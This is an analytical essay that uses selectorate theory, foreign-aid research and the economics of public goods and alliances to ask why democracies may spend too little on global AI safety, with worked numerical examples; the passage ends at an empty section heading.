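# Why democracies with large winning coalitions may still underprovide global safety

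## Winning coalitions, public goods and global safety

Selectorate theory explains what governments do by how many people's support a leader needs to stay in office. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it around the turn of the century and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Its best-known prediction is that leaders who need many supporters, as in a democracy, spend more on things that benefit everybody, while leaders who need few spend more on favours. Protection against a worldwide catastrophe, such as one caused by advanced artificial intelligence, also benefits everybody. But much of that benefit goes to people in other countries, who don't help keep the leader in office, so the theory does not settle whether democracies provide enough protection.

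### What leaders buy with a budget

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) sort the people of a country into nested groups. The residents (N) are everyone who lives there, and some or all of them belong to the selectorate (S), the people with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that every leader wants to keep the job, but that the cheapest way to do so varies from country to country.

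The number of people who choose a leader or keep one in power can be very small. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) recounts that when Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose among three candidates to succeed him. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, and so a large selectorate, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and a circle of kinsmen. By contrast, to win the American election of 1992, Bill Clinton needed more than the roughly 38 percent of the vote that went to George Bush.

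A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as offices, monopolies or bribes, which only some people receive. The leader can also supply public goods, such as the rule of law or national security, which reach everyone in the country whether they support the leader or not. Both come out of the same budget, and the leader keeps what is left.

Suppose a country has 25 million residents, 20 million of them in the selectorate, and its leader has $1 billion to spend. The leader can spend all of it on a disease-control programme worth $200 to each resident, or hand out money to the coalition instead.

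| Supporters the leader needs | Each supporter's share of $1 billion | Cost of giving each supporter $200 in cash | Cost of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $20,000 | $1 billion |
| 10 million | $100 | $2 billion | $1 billion |

A coalition of 100 would much rather have the cash. A coalition of 10 million would rather have the programme, and the changeover comes at 5 million supporters. Private goods get dearer as the coalition grows because the leader has to buy one for each member, whereas the programme costs the same however many supporters benefit from it. (The authors' own version has $1,000 to share among 10 or 100 people, against a public good worth $20 to each.)

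*Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides on the theory, derives a general rule from the same reasoning. Suppose a public good costs p and is worth 1 to each of a country's N residents. A leader who spends a total of D on private goods alone gives each of W supporters D/W. A leader who buys the public good first and divides the rest among them gives each supporter (D − p)/W + 1, which is larger exactly when p < W. The good is worth buying for the country as a whole whenever p < N, so if p lies between W and N, the residents would gain from a good that their leader has no reason to supply. A larger coalition narrows that gap, but both W and N count only people inside one country.

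The size of the selectorate matters because it affects what supporters can expect if they switch sides. A challenger can promise them money but cannot commit to keeping any particular person once in power, and a defector's chance of joining the new coalition is W/S. With 100 places and a selectorate of 20 million, that chance is one in 200,000, so a promised $10 million is worth only $50. The challenger does better to offer the disease programme, which is worth $200 to each supporter. To beat that offer, the incumbent has to pay each of the 100 supporters slightly more than $200, roughly $20,000 in all, and can keep nearly the whole billion. An incumbent who needs 10 million supporters cannot do this, because $200 in cash for each would cost twice the budget, and so has to spend the full billion on the programme.

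Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that democratic leaders attend to public goods because doing so keeps them in office, "not out of civic-mindedness", so their explanation doesn't depend on these leaders being better people.

A large coalition is also not quite the same thing as democracy. In many Indian constituencies a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so a leader may need to satisfy the patrons more than the voters. The four authors therefore score India's coalition at 0.75 out of 1, while its democracy score is mostly between 0.90 and 0.95. Coalition size also varies among democracies. According to *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on international relations, presidential systems have larger coalitions than parliamentary systems with single-member districts. "Large-coalition government" is the more exact term for a government whose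 leader needs the support of a large part of the population, and most such governments are democracies.

Substantial evidence supports the theory, though some of it is contested. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) compares a new measure of coalition size with eight common indicators of regime type and finds that it generally accounts better for 30 measures of what governments provide. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) argues that the statistical technique in the 2003 book biased its results by omitting relevant variables.

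### Private, club, public and global goods

Selectorate theory borrows its distinction between private and public goods from economics, which usually divides goods into four types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry classifies them by whether a supplier can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Food is a private good because a supplier can withhold it and whatever one person eats is gone. A film in a cinema is a club good because the cinema can turn people away, but one person's viewing leaves no less for others. Ocean fish are a common good because anyone with a boat can catch them, and each catch leaves fewer. A public good is one that nobody can stop others from using and that no one's use diminishes.

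Public goods differ in how far they reach. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, gives fireworks as an example of a local public good and national defence as an example of a national one. A stable climate is a global public good. The public goods in selectorate theory are public within a country. National defence protects all residents, whether or not they support the leader, but for a foreigner it looks more like a club good, a benefit reserved for members. A global safety good, by contrast, is a public good that lowers the risk of catastrophe for people in every country.

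A good's category can change. Radio broadcasts were a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, but stopped being one when digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners. A good can also change category if its owner keeps it secret, which matters a lot for AI.

Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay. In the encyclopedia's example, two people each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and both get zero. Each person is better off not paying, whatever the other does. Not paying brings 100 instead of 25 if the other person pays, and zero instead of a loss of 50 if the other does not. So neither pays, and they go without a station worth 200 to them together.

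*The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes contributing by giving up resources to produce something from contributing by holding back from harm, as when factories limit pollution. It treats climate change as a problem of holding back among nations, in which all end up worse off than if all had cut emissions, yet each has reason to leave the cutting to others. An important exception is that when there are few contributors and the good matters enough, contributing can be in a contributor's own interest even if nobody else does.

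### Global safety goods in AI

In AI, the public good is a low risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Developers and governments can supply it in several ways.

One is to publish safety research. A laboratory that works out how to interpret what happens inside a model, or how to make a model harder to trick, pays for the work once. After publication, every other laboratory can use the method without reducing the first laboratory's ability to use it.

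Testing frontier models, the most capable of their day, is less open, because the testers may keep their methods and results to themselves. But if they find before release that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the problem, people everywhere are safer.

Securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is another case. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Guarding them protects people in any country whom a thief might use the model to harm. It also protects the developer's commercial lead, so the developer has a private reason to pay for at least part of this public good.

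Agreed limits on development require restraint instead of effort. If governments or companies agree not to train systems above some level of capability until certain safeguards exist, countries that never signed are safer as well. Each party gives up what it would have gained by going ahead, and a party that secretly breaks the agreement gets that gain along with most of the protection.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI safety measures should be treated as a global public good. Its sixteen authors, who come from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere, do not all endorse every point. The paper reasons that harm from an unsafe system can cross borders, so a measure that prevents it also protects people in other countries, and the knowledge behind the measure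 is not used up when others apply it. Whoever funds the measure bears the full cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit. Companies and states can therefore expect to benefit from safety work that they did not fund, and when enough of them count on this, total investment falls below what would be best for all. States also worry that a rival will spend less on safety and put the money into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

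How much damage one free rider does depends on how contributions combine, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In the first, only the total counts. Protecting the ozone layer, for example, required all the nations that produced or consumed the damaging chemicals to take part. In the second, the weakest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone, as when a disease spreads from the one country that failed to watch for it. In the third, the best single effort is enough. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, could benefit the whole world wherever it came from. Published research mostly follows this third pattern, so one rich and willing country could do a lot of good alone. Securing model weights is closer to the disease case, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

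The paper acknowledges that the label "public good" does not always fit. A low risk of catastrophe may be a public good while the tools for achieving it are not. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and patents or secrecy can keep a testing method in few hands. Some safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Governments can share procedures for responding to incidents without much worry, but research on making advanced systems do what their developers intend may also improve those systems, so a government may not want a rival to have it. This seems the most serious difficulty for the present question, because a government that withholds a safety method for fear of helping a competitor turns it into a club good, however useful it would be to the rest of the world.

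Other problems are political. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid blame. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development, as many did in climate negotiations. Companies may invest less in safety research if they expect to have to share the results. Blomquist and colleagues give good reasons to expect a shortfall in AI safety, but they do not try to estimate its size. They list how to tell real safety gains from superficial ones among the questions for future research.

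### Two claims about underprovision

Underprovision means supplying less of a good than would be best for everyone it affects. People who say that democracies underprovide global safety often conflate the claim that democracies supply less of it than the world needs with the claim that they supply no more of it than autocracies do.

The claim that democracies spend too little on global safety and the claim that they spend more than autocracies can each be true without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a country ought to spend $10 billion a year on AI safety, counting the benefits to people everywhere. If a democracy spends $4 billion and an otherwise similar autocracy spends $1 billion, the democracy spends four times as much but still falls well short. If both spend $4 billion, both fall short and the size of the coalition has made no difference. If both spend $10 billion, neither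 falls short, and the democracy still does no better than the autocracy.

The claim that democracies supply too little global safety also needs different evidence from the claim that they do no better than autocracies. The first requires some idea of what safety costs and what it is worth to people in all countries. The second requires a comparison of governments that differ in coalition size but have similar wealth, technical ability and exposure to the danger. A reason for neglecting global safety that applies equally to every government supports the first claim but does not affect the second.

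Selectorate theory predicts that leaders with larger winning coalitions will supply more public goods than leaders with smaller ones, but not that any leader will supply the amount that is best for the world. Democracies could therefore fall far short of what the world needs without refuting the theory. Applying it to global safety would be much harder to defend if large-coalition governments did no better than comparable small-coalition ones.

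Democracies may underprovide global safety because foreigners have no vote and each government can hope to benefit from safety that others pay for. A lead in AI may also bring a country wealth and military power that its own voters share, which gives their leader a reason to put speed ahead of caution. The main counterargument is that a catastrophe would harm those voters too, so even a leader who cared only about them might have reason to spend heavily on safety.

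## The argument that foreigners fall outside a democratic leader's coalition

A democratic leader has to please a large part of the country's population, but people in other countries can't help keep the leader in office or vote for a rival. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, two of the developers of selectorate theory, argue that democratic leaders therefore deal with other countries in ways that satisfy voters at home, and that people in those countries often end up worse off. Their evidence comes from military intervention and foreign aid, and Bueno de Mesquita did part of the work with George Downs. If the same reasoning holds for global safety, a democracy will protect foreigners from catastrophe only to the extent that its own voters benefit.

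The argument applies even to leaders who care about foreigners. Suppose a president with a budget of $100 billion spends $5 billion on making foreigners safer, in a way that does nothing for voters at home. A challenger can promise those voters the full $100 billion. If voters care only about what they receive themselves, the president's spending makes her easier to beat, and over time most officeholders will be people who don't spend money this way. The reasoning fails if enough voters want foreigners to be safe, which surveys can measure, because the $5 billion then buys something those voters value.

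### Military intervention

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, ask whether military intervention makes a country more democratic, and whether it matters who intervenes. Their starting point is that people in the target country do not belong to the intervening leader's selectorate, so the leader values that country's institutions only for how they benefit voters at home. Those voters may want a military base or an end to cross-border attacks, and the leader will favour whichever kind of government there is most likely to deliver those things.

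The government that best serves a democratic intervener will often not be a democracy. An elected leader in the target country has to satisfy its own voters, who may want the intervener's military base closed. An autocrat who depends on a few hundred officers can keep the base open against everyone else's wishes, as long as the officers get their money. A democratic intervener may therefore end up protecting an autocrat because it answers to its own voters. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs say that their reasoning generally, though not always, predicts that intervention will bring little benefit for democracy. The same reasoning allows an exception when the people of the target country already want what the intervener's voters want, since an elected government there would serve the intervener just as well.

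To test this, they compared how democracy developed after an intervention with an estimate of how it would have developed without one. They had separate hypotheses for interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations, and report strong support for all three.

thirdwave's blog post *Foreign Aid* (2015) reproduces part of a paper in which Bueno de Mesquita writes that interventions by democracies tend to hold back democratisation. He adds that this is true of both the United States and France once the analysis accounts for how difficult each target was.

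These poor results do not on their own show that the intervening leaders were indifferent. Countries where foreign armies intervene are usually in serious trouble already, and it is hard to estimate how they would have fared otherwise. A leader might also sincerely try to build a democracy and fail.

### Paying foreign governments for policy

Foreign aid shows motives more clearly, because a donor chooses whom to pay and how much. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) and *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) treat aid as a purchase, in which the donor's leader pays a foreign leader to adopt a policy that the donor's voters want. One example, from the paper that thirdwave reproduces, is Egypt, which made peace with Israel and receives a lot of aid.

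The policy is a public good for the donor's citizens, so the rule from the Chicago lecture slides applies. A leader buys a good worth $1 to each resident if it costs less than $1 per supporter, because the money would otherwise go to those supporters as cash. Suppose a democracy has 120 million residents, its leader needs the support of 60 million of them, and a foreign naval base is worth $1 to each resident. The leader will pay up to $60 million for the base, while a leader who needed only 1,000 supporters would pay no more than $1,000. The model therefore predicts that aid will come from governments with large coalitions.

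Suppose the country that would host the base has 20 million residents, and each would dislike the base as much as losing $10. Its leader can accept the deal and stay in power by compensating each supporter for the loss, while everyone else bears it.

| Supporters the recipient's leader needs | Least the leader can accept | Will the donor pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 5 million | $50 million | Yes |
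| 10 million | $100 million | No |

A real leader would hold out for more than the minimum, but the order would stay the same. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith derive that governments with small coalitions are the most likely to strike a deal because they are the cheapest to satisfy. They also derive that, among governments that strike a deal, those with larger coalitions receive more because they have more people to compensate. They expect the payment to be higher for richer recipients, since an extra dollar matters less to them, and for more important policies.

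A leader who draws a small coalition from a large selectorate is especially likely to receive aid. This is probably because supporters who defect are unlikely to get a place in the next coalition, so they will accept an unpopular concession for a smaller reward.

In the example, the donor's residents gain $120 million from the base and the host country's residents lose $200 million. The aid only moves money from one country to the other, so the world is $80 million worse off. Both leaders still want the deal, and so do the donor's voters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that aid benefits the leaders on both sides and harms the recipient's citizens but not the donor's. They add that the model explains why many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there.

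In the paper that thirdwave reproduces, Bueno de Mesquita says that aid harms the recipient country's citizens in two ways. They lose a policy they preferred, because a donor would not need to pay for a concession the citizens already wanted. Their leader also becomes harder to remove, because the aid pays for his supporters' loyalty.

The tests in both articles support the model's predictions about who gives aid and who receives it. The 2007 article uses US Agency for International Development data from the years after the Second World War. The 2009 article covers aid from each member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to each recipient between 1960 and 2001. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith infer from the results that OECD members have little humanitarian motive for giving.

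The best evidence that donors are buying something is that they give more to recipients that are richer or that hold a policy that matters to the donor. A purely humanitarian donor would have little reason to do either. The other findings are weaker evidence of motive. A humanitarian donor would also send money to poor countries with small coalitions, because many of the world's poorest people live under autocrats, and it might give more to recipients with larger coalitions if it thought their governments would spend the money better. Even the two stronger findings don't rule out that donors have a humanitarian motive as well.

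Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also argue that the model settles an old dispute about why aid has done so little for growth. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and William Easterly disagree about the cause. Sachs says that donors give too little, while Easterly says that too much aid goes to governments that misuse it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, reply that donors must know both things, yet have carried on for decades. If the purpose is to buy policy, a donor has no reason to pay more than the going price or to care where the money ends up.

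That working paper looks for harm to recipients in a setting where need does not determine who gets the money. Ten members of the Security Council hold temporary two-year seats, and the United States places a high value on their votes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's finding that members receive 56 percent more aid than other countries. Election to the council depends mostly on regional arrangements and population, and only weakly if at all on wealth or earlier aid. Comparing members with similar non-members should therefore show what happens when a government suddenly gains a vote it can trade for aid.

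Over the two years on the council and the two years after, the economies of elected countries shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of countries that were not elected. On average, the elected countries also became less democratic and restricted their press more. The effects were strongest in countries that were not democracies to begin with, as the aid-for-policy model predicts. The comparison can't show that aid caused the decline, because a council seat changes how other governments treat a country in several ways, any of which could affect its economy or politics.

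### When donors care what happens abroad

Sarah Bermeo, a political scientist at Duke University, accepts that donors use aid to buy policy but disputes that this has to strengthen autocrats. In *Aid is Not Oil* (2016), she points out that earlier models treat aid as cash, which a government can spend on anything, including the loyalty of generals. Economists call aid fungible if it ends up as spare cash in the recipient's budget, whatever the donor meant it for. But donors can also pay for things the government would never have bought itself, such as vaccination in a district it neglects, and that aid frees no money for the generals.

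In her model, the donor chooses between fungible and non-fungible aid, and is worse off when fungible aid makes democracy less likely in the recipient country. The recipient's leader prefers cash, so the donor can buy a given favour for less in cash than in projects. Suppose the favour costs either $2 million in cash or $3 million in projects. The donor will fund the projects if avoiding the damage an autocrat would do with the $2 million is worth more to it than the extra $1 million, and will give the cash otherwise.

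Bermeo expects the choice to depend on how much the donor needs the favour. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies badly needed friendly governments. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, received hundreds of millions of dollars a year for supporting the fight against communists in Angola's civil war, and donors could hardly have believed that he was spending it on public services such as vaccination. After the Soviet Union collapsed, most developing countries mattered less to donors, who began to put more weight on democracy. Bermeo therefore predicts that aid helped autocrats resist democracy before 1990 but has mostly not done so since, except in countries that remain strategically important.

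She tested this on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010, leaving out aid from autocratic donors. She measured whether a country rose at least three points in a year on a 21-point democracy scale, which happened in 4 to 5 percent of cases in each period. During the Cold War, more aid was associated with a lower chance of such a rise. From 1993 on, the relationship was slightly positive but not statistically significant, and the difference between the periods was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.02). Oil revenue, which is always cash, showed no such improvement.

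As Bermeo expected, the exceptions were among the five countries that received the most American military aid in a given year. In those countries, more development aid was still associated with less democratic change after the Cold War.

Bermeo also went back to a 2010 article in which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that aid, like oil, helps autocrats survive. In their published results, oil makes it significantly less likely that a small-coalition leader will lose power. The estimate for aid is much smaller and could easily be chance (p = 0.87). Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that it is insignificant but still group aid with oil in their conclusions, which their results do not justify.

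Bermeo's reply weakens the claim that aid entrenches autocrats, at least for most recipients since the Cold War. The recipient's citizens still suffer the other loss, since they live with a policy that their government sold. They may now get schools or clinics in return, but they might not have agreed to the exchange. Bermeo warns against reading her results as evidence that aid causes democracy. Her data also stop in 2010, long before several rich democracies cut their aid budgets.

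Her model also does not explain why a donor would mind harming democracy abroad. Voters might care about the people who live there. Or, as the political scientist Judith Kelley argues in a passage that Bermeo quotes, Western governments increasingly came to see democracy abroad as good for their own security. If Kelley is right, donors changed their behaviour out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would predict. The data cannot separate the two motives, since both would lead donors to give dictators less cash after 1990.

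Donors took less care over what their aid did abroad when they badly wanted something from the recipient than when they had little at stake. This exception may matter more for global safety than the rule, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national power. If they behave as donors did towards strategically important recipients, they will be least concerned for people abroad when making the decisions where that concern would do the most good. This is an argument from analogy, and Bermeo's evidence for the exception comes from a handful of countries each year.

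### From harming foreigners to protecting them

In the aid model, the donor's voters want something that the recipient's citizens do not, such as a military base or a vote at the United Nations. With a global safety good, both populations want a lower risk of catastrophe, so the finding that accountability to voters can lead a democracy to harm foreigners does not apply directly. As in the aid model, however, the leader gives no weight to the benefit to foreigners.

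A similar deal could supply global safety. Suppose voters in a democracy worry that a laboratory in an autocracy will let thieves copy its most capable AI model. Their leader could pay the autocrat to have the laboratory improve its security, which would also make people in every other country safer, even though nobody bargained on their behalf. In the political model, such a deal is cheapest when the other government is poor and has a small coalition, but most countries that can build the most capable AI models are not poor.

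Jack Goldsmith, an American legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion about foreigners without using selectorate theory. His *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty* (2003) responds to philosophers who hold that rich countries have demanding duties to people everywhere. Goldsmith argues that elected governments lack both the mandate and the incentive to make altruistic sacrifices for people abroad. They lack the mandate because citizens set up and pay for a government to look after their own interests, so an official who gives tax revenue to strangers, unlike a private donor, is giving away other people's money. They lack the incentive because voters can punish leaders who spend money or soldiers' lives on people elsewhere.

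Goldsmith's point about mandate adds to the selectorate argument because it applies even to a leader who is certain to win the next election. Such a leader would have no electoral reason to neglect foreigners, but on Goldsmith's view would still have no authority to be generous with the voters' money. Voters could grant that authority by electing someone who promised to use it, so Goldsmith's conclusion, like the selectorate argument, depends on how much voters care about people abroad.

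Goldsmith's argument is about altruism, so it applies only to safety spending that costs a country's citizens more than it is worth to them. A government that prevents a catastrophe at home is not being altruistic, even if most of the people it saves live elsewhere. If a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion to the country's own citizens, they have good reason to want it whether or not it also helps foreigners. In AI, the argument might apply to testing whether a model's safeguards work in languages that few voters speak, or to helping a poor country prepare for an AI-driven cyberattack on its hospitals.

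The word "costly" narrows the argument further. If a government institute has already paid for a new testing method to protect its own citizens, publishing the method adds almost no expense. Neither Goldsmith's argument nor selectorate theory implies that a leader has any reason to refuse. That changes if secrecy gives the country an advantage that it would lose by publishing.

Foreigners also fall outside every autocrat's coalition, so their lack of a vote cannot by itself make democracies worse than autocracies at protecting them. Their exclusion does support the claim that democracies provide less safety than the world needs. Selectorate theory suggests that democracies have one disadvantage, because a small coalition leaves its leader most of the budget, and an autocrat who cared about the whole world could therefore fund global safety more easily than a democratic leader could. But the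 theory gives no reason to expect autocrats to care, and they could spend the money on themselves instead.

### Safety as a national club good

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, question whether leaders with large coalitions provide public goods even to their own citizens. They argue that this prediction depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Using simpler models with the same core assumptions, they find that leaders of more inclusive governments will not necessarily rely on public goods to stay in office, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. They still think the size of the winning coalition matters, and they propose a revised version of the theory.

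The earlier example of a disease-control programme shows why a club good might appeal to a leader. The programme gives $200 in benefits to every resident, including the leader's opponents. A supporter who switched sides would keep the $200 as long as the new leader kept the programme, so the programme does little to secure anyone's loyalty. If the leader instead opens clinics only in districts that support the government, supporters have something to lose. Favours to individuals would also create loyalty, but a leader who needs 10 million supporters cannot afford enough of them. A club good has some of the advantages of both public goods and individual favours, because many people can share it and the leader can still withhold it from opponents.

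Arena and Nicoletti's result is theoretical, and the evidence that governments with large coalitions provide more of many goods still supports the original prediction. But that evidence concerns what people receive inside a country. A government's own citizens benefit in the same way from a good that reaches the whole world and one that stops at the border, so the evidence cannot show which the government would rather supply.

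This is why a national club good, open to every citizen and closed to foreigners, is the main worry for global safety. A government can protect its entire population without favouring any group of voters, as selectorate theory predicts, and still leave everyone else exposed. In AI, this could happen if governments withhold safety research from rivals, a possibility Blomquist and colleagues raise. A government might keep a method for detecting dangerous capabilities to itself, or use a powerful model to find software flaws and fix them only in the systems its own hospitals and power stations use.

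Suppose a new safety method is worth $300 million to a country's own citizens if the government keeps it secret. If the government publishes it, foreigners gain $2 billion. Citizens at home gain another $20 million, because fewer accidents abroad will spread to them, but they lose $50 million because foreign competitors can build better products. Publication would be far better for the world, but a leader who counts only voters would keep the method secret, because publishing it would leave them $30 million worse off.

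The outcome depends on only two of those numbers, and the $2 billion is not one of them. If accidents abroad would cost the country's own citizens $200 million instead of $20 million, the same leader would publish the testing method without caring any more about foreigners. A government that keeps a testing method to itself may not be able to keep out the effects of a catastrophe abroad. The argument that leaders neglect foreigners because they can't vote is therefore strongest for harms that would stay abroad, and it weakens as the danger to the country's own voters grows.

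## How much global safety a nation buys when it counts only its own citizens

A leader who cares only about supporters at home will still buy some global safety, because a catastrophe would hurt those supporters too. The amount depends largely on how many people the leader counts. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, and its ratios are more informative than its dollar amounts.

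### One leader's choice

Suppose a leader with a budget of R spends x on a global safety good and shares the rest equally among W supporters. G is what all countries together spend on the good. Each supporter receives:

B ln G + (R − x)/W

The first term is what safety is worth to the supporter in dollars, with B setting how much people care about it. The second is the supporter's share of the cash. The natural logarithm, ln, gives safety spending diminishing returns, because each 1 percent increase in G is worth about B/100 to every person but costs more the higher spending already is.

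Suppose B is $100, so that each 1 percent increase in safety spending, G, is worth about $1 per person. A democracy has a winning coalition, W, of 100 million, and no other country contributes. When it spends $1 billion, another 1 percent costs $10 million, or 10 cents per supporter for a benefit of $1, so the leader keeps increasing spending. At $10 billion, another 1 percent costs each supporter $1, which equals the benefit, and the leader stops. One more dollar of safety is worth B/G to a supporter, while a share of that dollar in cash is worth 1/W. The leader stops when the two are equal, so G = W·B.

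The world would gain from spending much more. When total spending is $10 billion, another 1 percent costs $100 million and is worth $1 to each of 8 billion people. That is a benefit of $8 billion, eighty times the cost. The best total is G = N·B, or $800 billion, where N is the world's population.

| Whom the decision-maker counts | Number of people | Spending | Share of the world optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
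| An autocrat's coalition | 1 million | $100 million | 1/8,000 |
| A democratic leader's coalition | 100 million | $10 billion | 1/80 |
| All residents of that democracy | 340 million | $34 billion | about 1/24 |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $800 billion | 1 |

The democracy spends a hundred times as much as the autocracy, but still only an eightieth of the optimum. Most of the shortfall comes from leaving out people in other countries, since even a leader who counted all 340 million residents would spend only about 1/24 of the optimum. The share is W/N whatever the value of B. If extinction is at stake, though, B may be so large that even an eightieth of the optimum pays for a great deal of safety.

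The world optimum follows a rule that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* traces its history. Because many people benefit from the same unit of a public good, supply should grow until the cost of one more unit equals the sum of what it is worth to all of them. In the model, Samuelson's condition is N·B/G = 1, while the leader applies W·B/G = 1.

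Samuelson (1955), in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, adds that no decentralised market or voting mechanism can reach this optimum. One reason is that people can hide how much they value a public good and hope that others will pay. Governments can do this too. If other countries base a government's contribution to AI safety on how worried it is, it has a reason to seem less worried.

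Samuelson also separated efficiency from the ethical question of who should have how much, and the $800 billion figure depends on both. It is based on safety being worth $100 to everyone, but people in poor countries cannot pay as much as Americans can. If B averaged only $20 among the 7.66 billion people outside the democracy, the optimum would fall to about $187 billion, still almost 19 times what the democracy spends. Someone who thinks a poor person's safety matters as much as a rich person's would reject the lower figure.

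### Why a second democracy may add nothing

Acting alone, a second democracy whose leader needs 60 million supporters would spend $6 billion. But the larger democracy already spends $10 billion, and at that level another 1 percent costs $100 million and is worth only $60 million to the smaller democracy's coalition. So the smaller democracy spends nothing, and the total stays at $10 billion. Adding a third or a tenth democracy of the same size wouldn't change the total either.

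Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) derived this result for military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They asked whether national interest, without any appeal to American moral superiority, could explain why the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence in 1964 while Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. In their example, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis have a common enemy, so an army that either raises protects both. Each buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country alone. Big Atlantis values defence more, and once it has bought all it wants, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any. Because neither country adds the other's valuation to its own, as Samuelson's condition requires, the alliance ends up with too little defence, and Big Atlantis pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits.

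The split between large and small allies is less extreme when income affects how much protection a country buys. A country that gets free protection is in effect richer, and may spend part of the gain on more protection. The smaller ally then contributes something, though less than its proportional share. In wartime or exceptional danger, a country might not cut its own effort at all when its allies do more. Olson and Zeckhauser mention Britain, which kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised. Smaller democracies might likewise keep funding AI safety if their voters saw an emergency, but the total would still be too small, because each would ignore the benefit to the others.

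Among the 14 NATO members for which Olson and Zeckhauser had data, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national product on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the result held after they allowed for income per person. Data from 14 countries in one year provide only a weak test, and there were exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, but it was also using its army against the independence movement in Angola. A country has a private reason to pay for forces that serve its own purposes, which makes the shortfall smaller. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies who distrust each other may therefore end up with larger forces.

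An article on E-IR, a website about international relations, reports several objections to the idea that small allies exploit large ones. A large ally's spending can strengthen its dominance over the others, bring orders to its arms industry, and pay for forces it can use for its own ends. A country that pays for most of the world's AI safety research would get similar benefits, since it would train the researchers and be first to use their results.

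*Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* extends the argument to climate change, where countries differ in vulnerability and past emissions. Countries may differ at least as much in AI, because few have frontier laboratories.

In a version of their article for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Olson and Zeckhauser recommend that allies either merge, at least in part, or agree to split the cost of additional forces by fixed percentages. Either remedy would raise the two democracies' combined spending to $16 billion. If they split the extra $6 billion in proportion to their coalitions, so that the country with the larger coalition pays 62.5 percent, each supporter in both countries pays $37.50 and gains safety worth about $47. Both leaders would want the deal, but $16 billion is only a fiftieth of the world optimum.

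*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) models countries whose costs rise faster the more they contribute, so small countries don't leave everything to large ones. A country acting alone contributes a − k, where a is the value to each country of one more unit of the good and k reflects how costly it is to supply. The contribution that is best for all countries together is na − k, where n is the number of countries. If a is 10, k is 2 and n is 20, each country contributes 8 when it should contribute 198. The shortfall is large even though smaller democracies contribute too.

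Harstad then lets some of the countries form an agreement, in which each of m members contributes ma − k. The benefit of staying in grows with the number of members, because each of the others contributes a little more, but a member's own cost grows roughly with the square of that number. So once there are more than three members, each would do better by leaving. Harstad notes that many real agreements are larger and that the limit of three comes from the particular equations.

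### A little weight on foreigners

The model so far gives foreigners no weight. Suppose instead that the leader of the larger democracy counts each of the 7.66 billion foreigners as 1 percent of a supporter. Together they add the equivalent of 76.6 million supporters, so spending rises by about 77 percent, from $10 billion to $17.7 billion.

Such a small weight has a large effect because there are so many foreigners. It also requires little generosity from each voter. A leader would apply this weight if every supporter were willing to give up 77 cents to make every person abroad $1 better off, on top of the $1 the supporter would pay for the same benefit at home. If the members of the autocrat's coalition were equally generous, his spending would also rise by 77 percent, and the democracy would still spend a hundred times as much as he does.

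Even with this extra weight, the nation spends only about 1/45 of the world optimum. If it gave each foreigner 10 percent of a citizen's weight, it would spend about 1/9.

### What the model leaves out

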